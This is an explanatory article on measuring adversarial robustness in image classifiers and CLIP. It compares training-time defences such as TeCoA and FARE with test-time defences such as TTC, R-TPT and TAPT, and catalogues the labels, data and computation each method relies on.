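# Comparing test-time and training-time robustness methods fairly: labelled data, robust checkpoints and other resources

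## Two kinds of defence and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Carefully chosen changes to a picture's pixels, too small for a person to notice, can make a network that recognised a cat return "lorry" instead. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they have proposed two broad kinds of defence. A training-time defence changes the model's weights, the numbers that the network learned from data, before the model is used. A test-time defence works during inference, when the model receives a picture to classify, and changes the picture, the text prompt, the internal features or the model itself.

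### Budgets, threat models and two accuracies

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly puts an image $x$ in class $c$, another image $z$ is an adversarial example when the classifier's highest-scoring class for $z$ is not $c$ and the distance between $x$ and $z$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the attack budget. The most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most four levels.

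Budgets differ between datasets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's standard leaderboard, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (1.28 million labelled training photographs in a thousand classes). The threat model consists of the budget and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients through the network, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker.

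Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute that exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 clean images right and an attack then makes it misclassify 300 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a better attack causes another 100 errors, the figure falls to 50%, though the model is the same. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and how close it is to the true value depends on the attack.

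Behind robust accuracy stands a quantity called the worst-case or adversarial risk:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $f$ is the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation and $L$ a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The maximum picks the most damaging perturbation for each image separately, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula equals one minus the robust accuracy.

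### How attacks measure it: PGD and AutoAttack

Most attacks are attempts to solve the inner maximum. The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

For a network with weights $\theta$, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel that has moved beyond the budget to within it.

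Measured robustness depends a good deal on the number of attack steps. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 pixel levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

PGD sometimes fails even when it runs for more steps. Croce and Hein attribute its failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the right class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. When they divided all the output scores of a published CIFAR-10 model by a constant, the model's decisions stayed the same but PGD became far more effective. The original model had therefore looked robust largely because PGD could not make progress against it.

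Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image.

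AutoAttack has no settings for the user to tune, so researchers cannot weaken the test by accident. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the result was more than ten percentage points lower. They propose it as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

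AutoAttack is also suited to only some models. *RobustBench* admits only models that give usable gradients, return the same answer every time and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Many test-time defences break at least one of these rules, so the leaderboard ranks mostly training-time defences. A reader who wants to compare both kinds has to rely on the tables in individual papers.

### Adversarial training

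The main training-time defence is adversarial training: put adversarial examples into the training set, and keep making fresh ones as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around the risk formula:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights (seven in their CIFAR-10 experiments), then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

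This procedure uses the label $y$ twice. PGD perturbs the image to move the model's prediction away from $y$, and the weight update then trains the model to predict $y$ despite the perturbation. Standard adversarial training therefore requires labelled images, although some variants replace $L$ with a loss that does not use labels.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The architecture that reached 87.3% in the experiment above reaches 95.2% with ordinary training. Robust models have improved a great deal since those 2017 results. Of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel (2026) took from RobustBench for *VanillaBench*, the most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. But when Bunzel compared 96 of these CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained models of the same or a closely related architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was still 7.59 points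 lower on average.

### CLIP and its adversarial fine-tuning

Much of the recent comparison between the two kinds of defence concerns CLIP (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*), a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. It is trained to match each image in a batch with its text, using a loss that pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes those of all other combinations apart.

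A user can turn CLIP into a classifier with little extra work. To sort pictures into the classes of a new dataset, the user writes a short prompt for each class name, such as "a photo of a dog", and passes the prompts through the text encoder. CLIP then assigns each picture to the prompt whose embedding is closest to the picture's own. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification because the model has not trained on the dataset in question, though it may well have seen many pictures of the same classes during training. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training images.

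CLIP is not robust to adversarial attacks. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 61.51% on clean images to 2.70% under ten steps of PGD with a budget of only 1/255.

Adversarial fine-tuning applies adversarial training to the finished model instead of starting from scratch. The best-known method is TeCoA. As *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) sets it out, TeCoA freezes the text encoder and solves

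$$\min_\omega\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}-\log p_\omega(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i)$$

where $\omega$ stands for the weights of the image encoder and $p_\omega$ for the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct class name. This is the earlier min-max problem with class names in place of a fixed output layer, so labels are still necessary. The original recipe, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), used two steps of PGD at 1/255 for ten epochs, that is, ten passes through the training data. The hope is that robustness learned on one dataset will carry over to others, and to a fair extent it does. A second method, FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), fine-tunes on images alone and ignores their labels.

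Papers on CLIP measure robustness with different attacks. *Robust CLIP* uses the first two parts of AutoAttack, with 100 iterations each. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses 100-step PGD, the full AutoAttack and CW, while Xing and colleagues use ten-step PGD for their main results. Each attack gives an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so results from different papers are not directly comparable, even at equal budgets.

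### Defending at test time

A test-time defence starts from a fixed model, the base model, and adds computation for each incoming image. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine such defences and found all of them less robust than claimed. The paper sorts the defences by two principles. Input purification alters the image before the base model classifies it. Model adaptation alters the model's parameters, internal state or activations to suit the image, and is also used against natural changes in the data such as blur.

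Xing and colleagues' own defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), is a form of input purification. When a little random noise is added to an image, CLIP's embedding of it moves less if the image is adversarial than if it is clean. TTC adds such noise and measures how far the embedding moves. A large shift means the image is probably clean, so TTC makes no further change. A small shift suggests an attack, so TTC uses two steps of PGD, within a budget of 4/255, to push the embedding as far as it can from where it started, on the assumption that any other position is likely to be better. TTC needs no label, because it uses the image's own embedding as the reference point, and it leaves CLIP's weights unchanged.

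*R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is an example of model adaptation that adjusts the text prompt to each test image. It first makes many altered copies of the image, by cropping and similar operations, and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then tunes the prompt to make the prediction for each of these copies more confident still. Finally, it combines the predictions for all the copies, giving little weight to any copy whose embedding is far from its neighbours, as the adversarial original's tends to be. Sheng and colleagues report that robust accuracy on a dataset of pet photographs rose from 0.0% to 74.2%. They computed the attack on plain CLIP, before adaptation.

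### Two kinds of defence in one table

Since methods of both kinds end in a clean and a robust accuracy, authors naturally print them together. These are four rows from the main results of Xing and colleagues, averaged over 16 datasets, with ten-step PGD at 1/255:

| Method | Work done before deployment | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 61.51% | 2.70% |
| TeCoA | fine-tuning on labelled images | 40.25% | 26.54% |
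| FARE | fine-tuning on the same images, labels unused | 51.02% | 20.00% |
| TTC | none | 59.75% | 39.17% |

TTC beats TeCoA by 12.6 points in robust accuracy and 19.5 points in clean accuracy, and it required only CLIP's public weights. This lead does not by itself show that TeCoA's retraining was wasted effort.

However, the methods in the two rows use different resources. For TeCoA, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small labelled pictures in 200 classes, after holding back a tenth of them. They then tested it on 16 other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet itself the order reverses, with TeCoA at 48.64% robust accuracy and TTC at 20.64%. So someone who has labelled images like those the system will classify could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. TTC also runs extra computation on every image it classifies, which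 TeCoA does not.

The two defences also face different attacks. Xing and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker knows the deployed model's weights but not what the user does at test time. TeCoA's defence consists entirely of its weights, so PGD attacks all of it. The attack on TTC is defence-unaware, because PGD targets plain CLIP and the counterattack is applied afterwards. An attacker who knew about the counterattack could take it into account when choosing the perturbation, so 39.17% is only an upper bound on TTC's robust accuracy against that attacker, and the true figure may be much lower.

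## Deciding what the comparison is for and listing what each method uses

How much TTC's 12.6-point lead over TeCoA matters depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. Anyone setting up or reading such a comparison has to decide its purpose, then list what each method used to get its score.

### What the comparison should settle

Readers bring at least three questions to a robustness table, and they often leave the choice between them unspoken.

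The deployment question is which defence a particular deployer should choose, given the resources that deployer has. A comparison that answers it should give every method the same number of labelled images, the same computing time per image and the same set of downloadable weights. Each method may use any or all of these. If the deployer already has labelled images, working without them doesn't count in a method's favour.

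The added-value question is how much a method adds to its base model. To answer it, an experimenter runs the same base model with and without the method, on the same images and against equally strong attacks, and reports the difference. The starting weights and their training data must match exactly, or the difference will include their effect as well as the method's. Methods may differ in the additional resources they use, provided the experimenter lists them.

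The ceiling question is how much robustness anyone can reach on a task at a given budget. RobustBench mostly serves this purpose. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) notes that the leading methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 add between one million and 100 million synthetic images to the original 50,000. These extra images are legitimate for finding the ceiling, but if only one of two training algorithms used them, nobody could tell which algorithm was better.

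| Question | What has to be equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | the pool of resources open to the deployer, the expected attacker, the test images | how much of the pool each method uses |
| Added value | base weights and their training data, test images, strength of attack | resources that the method itself brings, if listed |
| Ceiling | task, attack budget, strength of attack | everything else |

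The ranking of defences can depend on the question being asked. Among the nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested, Anti-adversary, which nudges each image towards the class the model already predicts, had the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 66.6% against a black-box attack. Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), which cleans the image with a second network, scored only 33.7%. But ADP ranks higher if the question is how much a defence improves its base model. It added 33.7 points to a base model that scored 0.0%, while Anti-adversary added nothing to one that already scored 66.6%. A deployer would also want to know that ADP took 176 times as long per image as its base model.

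### The dispute over unfair advantage

Papers on test-time defences for CLIP tend to begin by criticising the alternatives. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) objects that adversarial training, robust fine-tuning, diffusion-based purification and adversarial prompt tuning typically require additional data, labels, compute-intensive retraining or auxiliary models. Diffusion purification is on the list, although it runs at test time, because it needs a large extra network. It is sensible to group the methods this way, by the resources they need.

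Sheng and colleagues make the best case for the complaint. Pre-training a model like CLIP takes more data and computing power than most deployers have, so they pick one of a few public versions, which attackers can also study. Many deployers also do not know what they will classify next month. CLIP appeals to them because they can start a new task with just a new list of class names. A defence that requires labelled pictures for every new list removes that advantage, while one that needs only the incoming picture keeps it. This is a strong argument about deployment, as long as the deployer has no labels. It has no bearing on added value, because a method that uses expensive labels may still be excellent.

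The natural reply is that deployers who rely on downloaded models can download robust weights as easily as CLIP, once somebody has published them. TeCoA's fine-tuning happens once, on one dataset, and Xing and colleagues themselves describe how the resulting model then works on many other classification tasks without further training. It would be inconsistent to count TeCoA's labelled images against the deployer but not CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, since the deployer collected neither. This too is an argument about deployment. It does not apply where nobody has published robust weights for the architecture the deployer needs, or for a suitable attack budget. It also does not apply to methods that need new labelled training for every task, as adversarial prompt tuning usually does.

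Supporters of training-time defences also object when a test-time defence is added to a robust checkpoint, because the defence then benefits from labels that someone else used to train the checkpoint. Singh and colleagues, for instance, added their method to a RobustBench model trained with additional data. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.53% to 61.02% with the best setting of the method's one parameter. A reader who found 61.02% in a row marked "test-time defence", next to a method running on ordinary weights, might credit the defence with 61 points when it added about one and a half. Authors can address this by printing the base model's score beside the defended one, as Singh and colleagues do. The objection is about how much of the score comes from the defence, so it gives someone deploying the model no reason to refuse the improvement.

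Finally, a defender under attack may care only about the result. Jang and colleagues mention medical AI, autonomous driving and public surveillance as places where a small failure of perception can do great harm. An operator of such a system who has labels, robust weights and time for slow inference should use all of them together, regardless of whose labels they were. This argument applies to the ceiling question, or to the deployment question for a deployer with a very large budget. It does not show that the top-ranked method is the better idea, since that method may rank first because of its data. It also assumes that the defender will get the reported result in practice. A result measured against a defence-unaware attack does not assure this, because real attackers choose their own attacks.

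Applying each argument only to the question it addresses resolves most of this disagreement. The rest depends largely on how many deployers lack labels for their task and how often a suitable robust checkpoint exists, which the papers seldom investigate.

### Drawing up the inventory

Croce and colleagues recorded whether each of their nine defences used an iterative algorithm, an auxiliary network, randomness or external data, and how long it took compared with its base model. Seven used an auxiliary network and one used external images. This short list covers much of what matters for CIFAR-10 classifiers, but defences for CLIP need a longer one because much of what they use exists before the experiment begins.

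**Labels and unlabelled images.** The amount of data matters as well as the kind. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tuned its baselines on 16 images from each ImageNet class, about 16,000 of the 1.28 million labelled images. A table that lists only "ImageNet" doesn't show whether a method used that subset or the full set. FARE belongs in the column for unlabelled images.

**Pre-training data and starting weights** need separate entries. Two methods may both start from "CLIP" but use different versions of it, and one may start from a robust checkpoint that was trained using labels that don't appear in the method's own description.

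Some defences need an **auxiliary network**, and diffusion purification is the obvious example. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. To try to mask the attack, the defence adds noise to the incoming picture, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. ADP, a closely related method, adds random noise, takes ten cleaning steps, repeats the whole procedure ten times and averages the classifier's predictions. The cleaning network was trained on its own set of images, which belong in the inventory even if they are unlabelled.

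**Class names.** Zero-shot CLIP always needs a class list, so authors rarely count it as a resource, but some defences depend on it more than others. R-TPT tunes the prompt using CLIP's confidence over the listed classes, so a different list would change the defence itself. TTC's counterattack uses only the image encoder, so it would be the same for any list.

**Stored statistics and calibration data.** A method may use statistics computed in advance from a dataset, as TAPT does, or a threshold that someone had to set. TTC counterattacks only when the relative shift in an image's embedding falls below 0.2, a value that Xing and colleagues selected on clean images. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this default on eight datasets and three versions of CLIP, and found that its accuracy at detecting adversarial images fluctuated strongly. A careful deployer might therefore want to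 check the threshold on some clean images of the kind the model will be used on, which is a modest data requirement.

**Test batches.** Some defences can work on a single image, while others use several at once. The code for one purifier in Croce and colleagues' study contrasts each image with others from the same batch, so a service that receives single photographs could not use it in that form.

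**The assumed attack budget.** Adversarial training assumes an attack budget, because the trainer has to choose how much the training attacks may change each image. Test-time defences can assume one too. Hedge Defense, another of the nine, alters each image by up to 8/255, the same budget the attacker had in the tests, but a real defender would not know that number in advance.

**Computing time.** Preparation costs something once and inference costs something for every picture, so the two need separate columns.

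### TAPT and TAME: prompts with ImageNet behind them

TAPT shows best how resources can slip out of sight. It builds on adversarial prompt tuning (APT), which leaves CLIP's weights alone and replaces the hand-written words "a photo of a" with learned vectors. Some versions also insert learned vectors into the image encoder. If $P_v$ and $P_t$ stand for the visual and textual prompts, $I$ and $T$ for the two encoders, and $x'$ for the attacked version of the image $x$, the trainer solves

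$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(I(x',P_v),\,T(y,P_t)\big)\right]$$

This is again adversarial training, but it optimizes the prompts instead of the weights. It still uses the label $y$. After training, the prompts stay fixed for all test images.

Wang and colleagues wanted prompts that adapt to each picture. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Start from prompts that APT has tuned on ImageNet for 100 epochs.
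2. Make 63 random crops and flips of the test picture. From these and the original, keep the 10% on which CLIP is most confident.
3. Compute a loss on the kept copies and take one gradient step on the prompts.
4. Classify the picture with the new prompts, then reset them for the next one.

The loss in step 3 has three parts:

$$L_{\text{TAPT}}=L_{\text{entropy}}+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}}$$

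The entropy term is small when the copies, taken together, point confidently to one class. It needs nothing beyond the test picture and the class names. The other two terms compare the picture's internal features with stored values. For a network of $N$ layers,

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\Big(d\big(m_l,\,m_l^{\text{adv}}\big)+d\big(v_l,\,v_l^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big)$$

where $m_l$ and $v_l$ list the mean and the variance of each feature at layer $l$ over the kept copies, and $d$ adds up the absolute differences between two such lists. The values marked "adv" come from running ImageNet through CLIP with the adversarially tuned prompts. $L_{\text{clean}}$ has the same form, with values that the authors recorded using ordinarily tuned prompts. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two references equal weight.

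Wang and colleagues say that TAPT needs no task-specific training set or annotations. This is accurate for ten of their eleven test datasets, because the preparation uses only ImageNet. The eleventh is ImageNet itself, which is included in the average. They go further when discussing clean accuracy, saying that only the robust statistics came from ImageNet. Their algorithm and implementation details contradict this, because both start with prompts that APT tuned on ImageNet. One of their experiments also contradicts it, because TAPT with zero adaptation steps gives the same results as APT alone.

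Under AutoAttack at 1/255, with the same version of CLIP throughout, average robust accuracy was 0.1% for plain CLIP, 17.2% for the best APT variant and 53.8% for the matching TAPT variant. Tuning on ImageNet, which is done before any test image arrives, accounts for 17.1 points of TAPT's headline gain of 53.7 over plain CLIP. The test-time step adds the other 36.6, at least against an attacker who perturbs the image before adaptation begins. That figure also includes whatever the stored statistics contribute.

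That contribution may be large. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends TAPT by replacing the single prompt with a bank of five. A small routing network weights the prompts for each image, and the mixture then goes through the same kind of test-time tuning. Two extra loss terms discourage the router from always choosing the same prompt and the prompts from becoming copies of one another. The bank also starts with 100 epochs of adversarial tuning on ImageNet.

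The authors switched the loss terms on and off and measured robust accuracy on ImageNet:

| Loss terms in use | Resource that the terms need | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| neither (tuned prompts only) | tuning on ImageNet | 25.31% |
| entropy only | the test picture | 30.46% |
| alignment only | stored ImageNet statistics | 57.63% |
| both | both | 61.70% |

In TAME, the term that needs only the test picture added about 5 points, and the terms that need stored statistics added about 32. The statistics and the test pictures both came from ImageNet, so the benefit elsewhere could well be smaller. The starting figure is also uncertain, because the main results give 28.0% for what seems to be the same baseline. Neither problem gives much reason to doubt that the stored statistics contributed more, so describing TAME as a method that works from the test picture alone leaves out its largest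 source of improvement.

Wang and colleagues also ran R-TPT, which involves no ImageNet preparation. Its average under AutoAttack was 51.4%, against 53.8% for TAPT and 54.1% for TAME. All three are listed together as test-time defences, and R-TPT trails the other two by less than three points while using the fewest resources. TAME's advantage over TAPT is even harder to interpret, because TAME by default uses 256 versions of each picture and TAPT uses 64.

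### Robust Feature Inference: a defence made from the training set

Robust Feature Inference (RFI) adds no computation when classifying an image. Singh and colleagues divide a network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a last layer $\beta$, which turns those numbers into one score per class. RFI changes only the last layer.

It runs all the training images through $\phi$ and computes the covariance of the features, $\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of this matrix are directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the amount of variation among the training images along that direction. For each class $c$, with last-layer weights $\beta_c$, every direction receives a score:

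$$s_c(u_i)=\lambda_i\,(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2$$

RFI keeps the $K$ best directions for each class, pools them into a matrix $\tilde U$, and replaces $\beta$ with $\tilde U\tilde U^\top\beta$. The last layer's output then depends only on the features' components along the chosen directions.

As an invented example, suppose the training images vary a lot along $u_1$, with $\lambda_1=4$, and the class weight on it is 0.5. RFI's score for $u_1$ is then $4\times0.5^2=1$. The images hardly vary along $u_2$, with $\lambda_2=0.05$, but the class weight on it is 2, so its score is $0.05\times2^2=0.2$. An attacker would prefer $u_2$, since a small push along it moves the class score four times as far as the same push along $u_1$. If RFI keeps only one direction, it keeps $u_1$ and removes $u_2$. Singh and colleagues derive RFI's score for a simplified model in which the output is a linear function of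 fixed features, so for real networks it is a motivated rule of thumb without a guarantee.

The RFI paper presents its method as a test-time defence that needs no additional data. This is true in that RFI uses only the model's training data, but a deployer who downloads a checkpoint gets only the weights and has to obtain the training images separately. That takes minutes for CIFAR-10 but is impossible for CLIP, whose pre-training data are not public. Wang and colleagues used ImageNet as a substitute in TAPT for this reason. The projection requires images but no labels, though the base model's training will normally have used labels.

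The name "test-time" also fits RFI awkwardly, because RFI changes the weights once, before the first test image arrives. By that criterion, it is closer to a training-time defence that needs no gradient steps. A variant of RFI computes the covariance from test images, so it needs a batch of test data instead of the training set. Its robust accuracy was within about 1.5 points of the original's and was lower in most cases.

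RFI depends heavily on its starting weights. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, it raised robust accuracy from 1.02% to 4.35% under PGD computed on the defended model, and lowered clean accuracy by almost seven points.

### The inventory filled in

The table lists what each method uses beyond the test image. "Labels" means labels used after any pre-training, and the details come from the experiments described so far.

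| Method | Labels | Other images | Starting weights | Other networks | Stored or calibrated values | Built-in attack budget | Extra work per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | yes, Tiny-ImageNet | the same pictures | CLIP | none | none | yes | none |
| FARE | none | Tiny-ImageNet, labels unused | CLIP | none at test time | none | yes | none |
| APT | yes, 16 per ImageNet class | the same pictures | CLIP | none | tuned prompts | yes | almost none |
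| TTC | none | clean images for the threshold | CLIP | none | threshold of 0.2 | counterattack of up to 4/255 | up to two gradient steps on the picture |
| R-TPT | none | none | CLIP | none | none | none | altered copies, prompt tuning |
| TAPT and TAME | **yes, ImageNet, through APT** | **ImageNet** | CLIP | router in TAME | **tuned prompts; feature means and variances** | yes, through APT | 64 or 256 copies, one gradient step |
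| RFI | none for the projection; the base model's own | **the base model's training set** | any trained classifier, usually a robust checkpoint | none | changed last layer; choice of $K$ | only the base model's | none |
| Diffusion purification (as in ADP) | none for the purifier; the classifier's own | training images for the purifier | any trained classifier | purifying network | noise level, number of steps | none stated | 10 classifier and 200 purifier passes |

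Bold entries mark resources that are easy to miss in the papers' own summaries. All the CLIP methods need class names at test time, and no method's standard form needs a batch of test images.

TAPT's resources are much closer to APT's than to R-TPT's, even though sorting the rows by when the defence acts would put TAPT beside R-TPT. APT is therefore the baseline for measuring what TAPT's test-time step adds. R-TPT and TTC are natural to compare with each other, since both need little more than CLIP and a class list.

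Li and colleagues state that all the methods in their comparison use only the CLIP backbone and the same technique for making altered copies of the image, with no additional foundation models or external knowledge. Their defence, TTP, adds a border around the image, treats a large change in the embedding as a sign of an attack, and then adjusts the border to make CLIP more confident. They also include a simple baseline that averages CLIP's predictions over all the copies. They attacked the images with 100-step PGD at 4/255, computed without regard to the copies. Over eight datasets, robust accuracy was 0.0% for CLIP, 34.3% for plain averaging, 35.3% for R-TPT and 39.7% for TTP. Nearly all of R-TPT's 35-point gain over undefended CLIP therefore comes from using the altered copies, and its prompt tuning and weighting add one point over the baseline with the same resources.

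Equal resources can also put a method at a disadvantage. There were no other test-time defences for CLIP to compare with TTC, so Xing and colleagues adapted Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense, and left out methods that use auxiliary networks. This keeps the resources even, but Hedge Defense was designed for adversarially trained models, and plain CLIP lacks their robust weights. A poor score here therefore helps in deciding what to do with plain CLIP, but is only weak evidence about the merits of Hedge Defense.

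### What "training-free" and "label-free" cover

Xing and colleagues call TTC training-free, and it does leave the weights of the downloaded CLIP model unchanged. But the defence consists of CLIP's own image encoder, whose sensitivity to small changes in a picture comes from training on 400 million image-text pairs. The captions in those pairs supervise the model with human language, although they are not labels in the strict sense, because no annotator sorted the pictures into a fixed list of classes. A caption that mentions a dog provides much of what the label "dog" would, and without such captions CLIP could not classify images from class names.

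So "training-free" and "label-free" describe a method only from some starting point, which a good table marks. If we count from CLIP's release, TTC uses no training and no labels, while TeCoA uses the 100,000 labelled pictures in Tiny-ImageNet. If we count from scratch, both methods use CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, and TeCoA adds one Tiny-ImageNet picture for every 4,000 of them. The first count suits a deployer who takes CLIP as given, and the second suits someone who wants to know how much data a robust classifier needs in total.

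The phrases also mean different things in different papers. R-TPT uses no labels after pre-training, but it does train, updating a prompt for every picture. FARE uses no labels but requires a full round of fine-tuning. TAPT needs no labels at test time, but it starts from prompts that do need them. Papers would be clearer if they replaced these phrases with plain statements of whether weights or prompts are updated before deployment, whether any labels are used after pre-training, and whether the defence needs any data besides the test picture.

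CLIP's 400 million training pairs give neither TTC nor TeCoA an advantage over the other, provided both start from the same version of CLIP. They do matter when a table compares TTC's score on CIFAR-10 with that of a network adversarially trained from scratch on the dataset's 50,000 images. CLIP was trained on 8,000 times as many images, so the difference between the two scores could come from the data, the architecture or the defence.

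## Accounting for labelled and external data

Methods differ in the data they use after CLIP's pre-training, and papers often call all of it "labels" or "additional data". These terms cover three separate resources that a defender may have: pictures like the ones the system will classify, the correct class of each picture, and adversarial examples. PGD computes the adversarial examples from the pictures, so nobody has to collect them.

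Defenders can use a training-time method only if they have the resources it depends on, which may be images, adversarial examples or labels. A hospital with 100,000 unannotated scans has images and can compute adversarial examples, but has no labels. A firm that buys a labelled photo collection has labels, but perhaps no images from its own cameras.

### What TeCoA and FARE ask of their pictures

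Both methods fine-tune CLIP's image encoder, $\phi$, on adversarial examples. They differ in what they want the encoder to do with them.

TeCoA wants the right class name to win. If $\psi$ is the text encoder and $t_k$ the prompt for class $k$, CLIP's score for that class is the cosine similarity $f_k(x)=\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))$, which is large when the two embeddings point the same way. For a picture with label $y$ and $K$ possible classes, TeCoA's loss is

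$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y)=-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}}$$

TeCoA cannot run without labels, because the label determines which score goes in the numerator of its loss. It keeps CLIP's text embeddings as targets because, as *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains, ordinary adversarial training breaks the match between images and text that CLIP learned in pre-training, and with it the ability to classify from class names.

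That protects only the class names in the training set. *Robust CLIP* points out that the loss doesn't control the similarity between an image and any other text, so fine-tuning on ImageNet's thousand class names can badly distort CLIP's behaviour on other names.

FARE wants the encoder to behave as though the attack had not happened. Its loss compares the embedding of an altered picture $z$ with the embedding that the original CLIP, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, gives the clean picture:

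$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

This formula contains no label $y$. PGD searches for the perturbed image whose embedding is furthest from the original one, and the weight update moves that embedding back towards it. The original CLIP's embedding serves as the label, so the supervision comes from the captions used in pre-training.

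*Robust CLIP* also proves that this preserves classification from any list of class names, so the trainer does not need to know the prompts in advance. For every text $t$, the image's cosine similarity to $t$ changes by at most twice the distance between the old and new image embeddings, divided by the length of the longer one. For example, if both embeddings have length 10 and fine-tuning moves a picture's embedding by 0.5, its similarity to any prompt changes by at most $2\times0.5/10=0.1$.

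Training-time defences therefore do not necessarily need labels. FARE needs images and adversarial examples, and in principle any images will do. Its developers used ImageNet without the labels so that they could compare it with TeCoA. Other methods use looser supervision. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes AdvFLYP, which fine-tunes on image-text pairs from the web and also keeps the model's features and predictions close to those of the original CLIP. The captions still supervise the model, but nobody has to sort the images into classes, and the pairs need not resemble the test images.

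### The TTC experiment, one resource at a time

TTC uses almost the same formula as FARE, with the opposite purpose. After checking that the picture looks suspiciously stable, it computes

$$\delta_{\text{ttc}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big\|$$

with CLIP's original encoder. Xing and colleagues took the idea from a label-free attack by the group that developed FARE. FARE trains the encoder to resist this kind of perturbation, while TTC applies one to the incoming picture in the hope of undoing the attacker's.

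PGD approximates the maximum in two steps from a random start. TTC then averages the three perturbations (the random start and the result of each step), with weights proportional to $e^{2j}$ for step $j$. The random start gets about 2% of the weight, the first step 12% and the second 87%.

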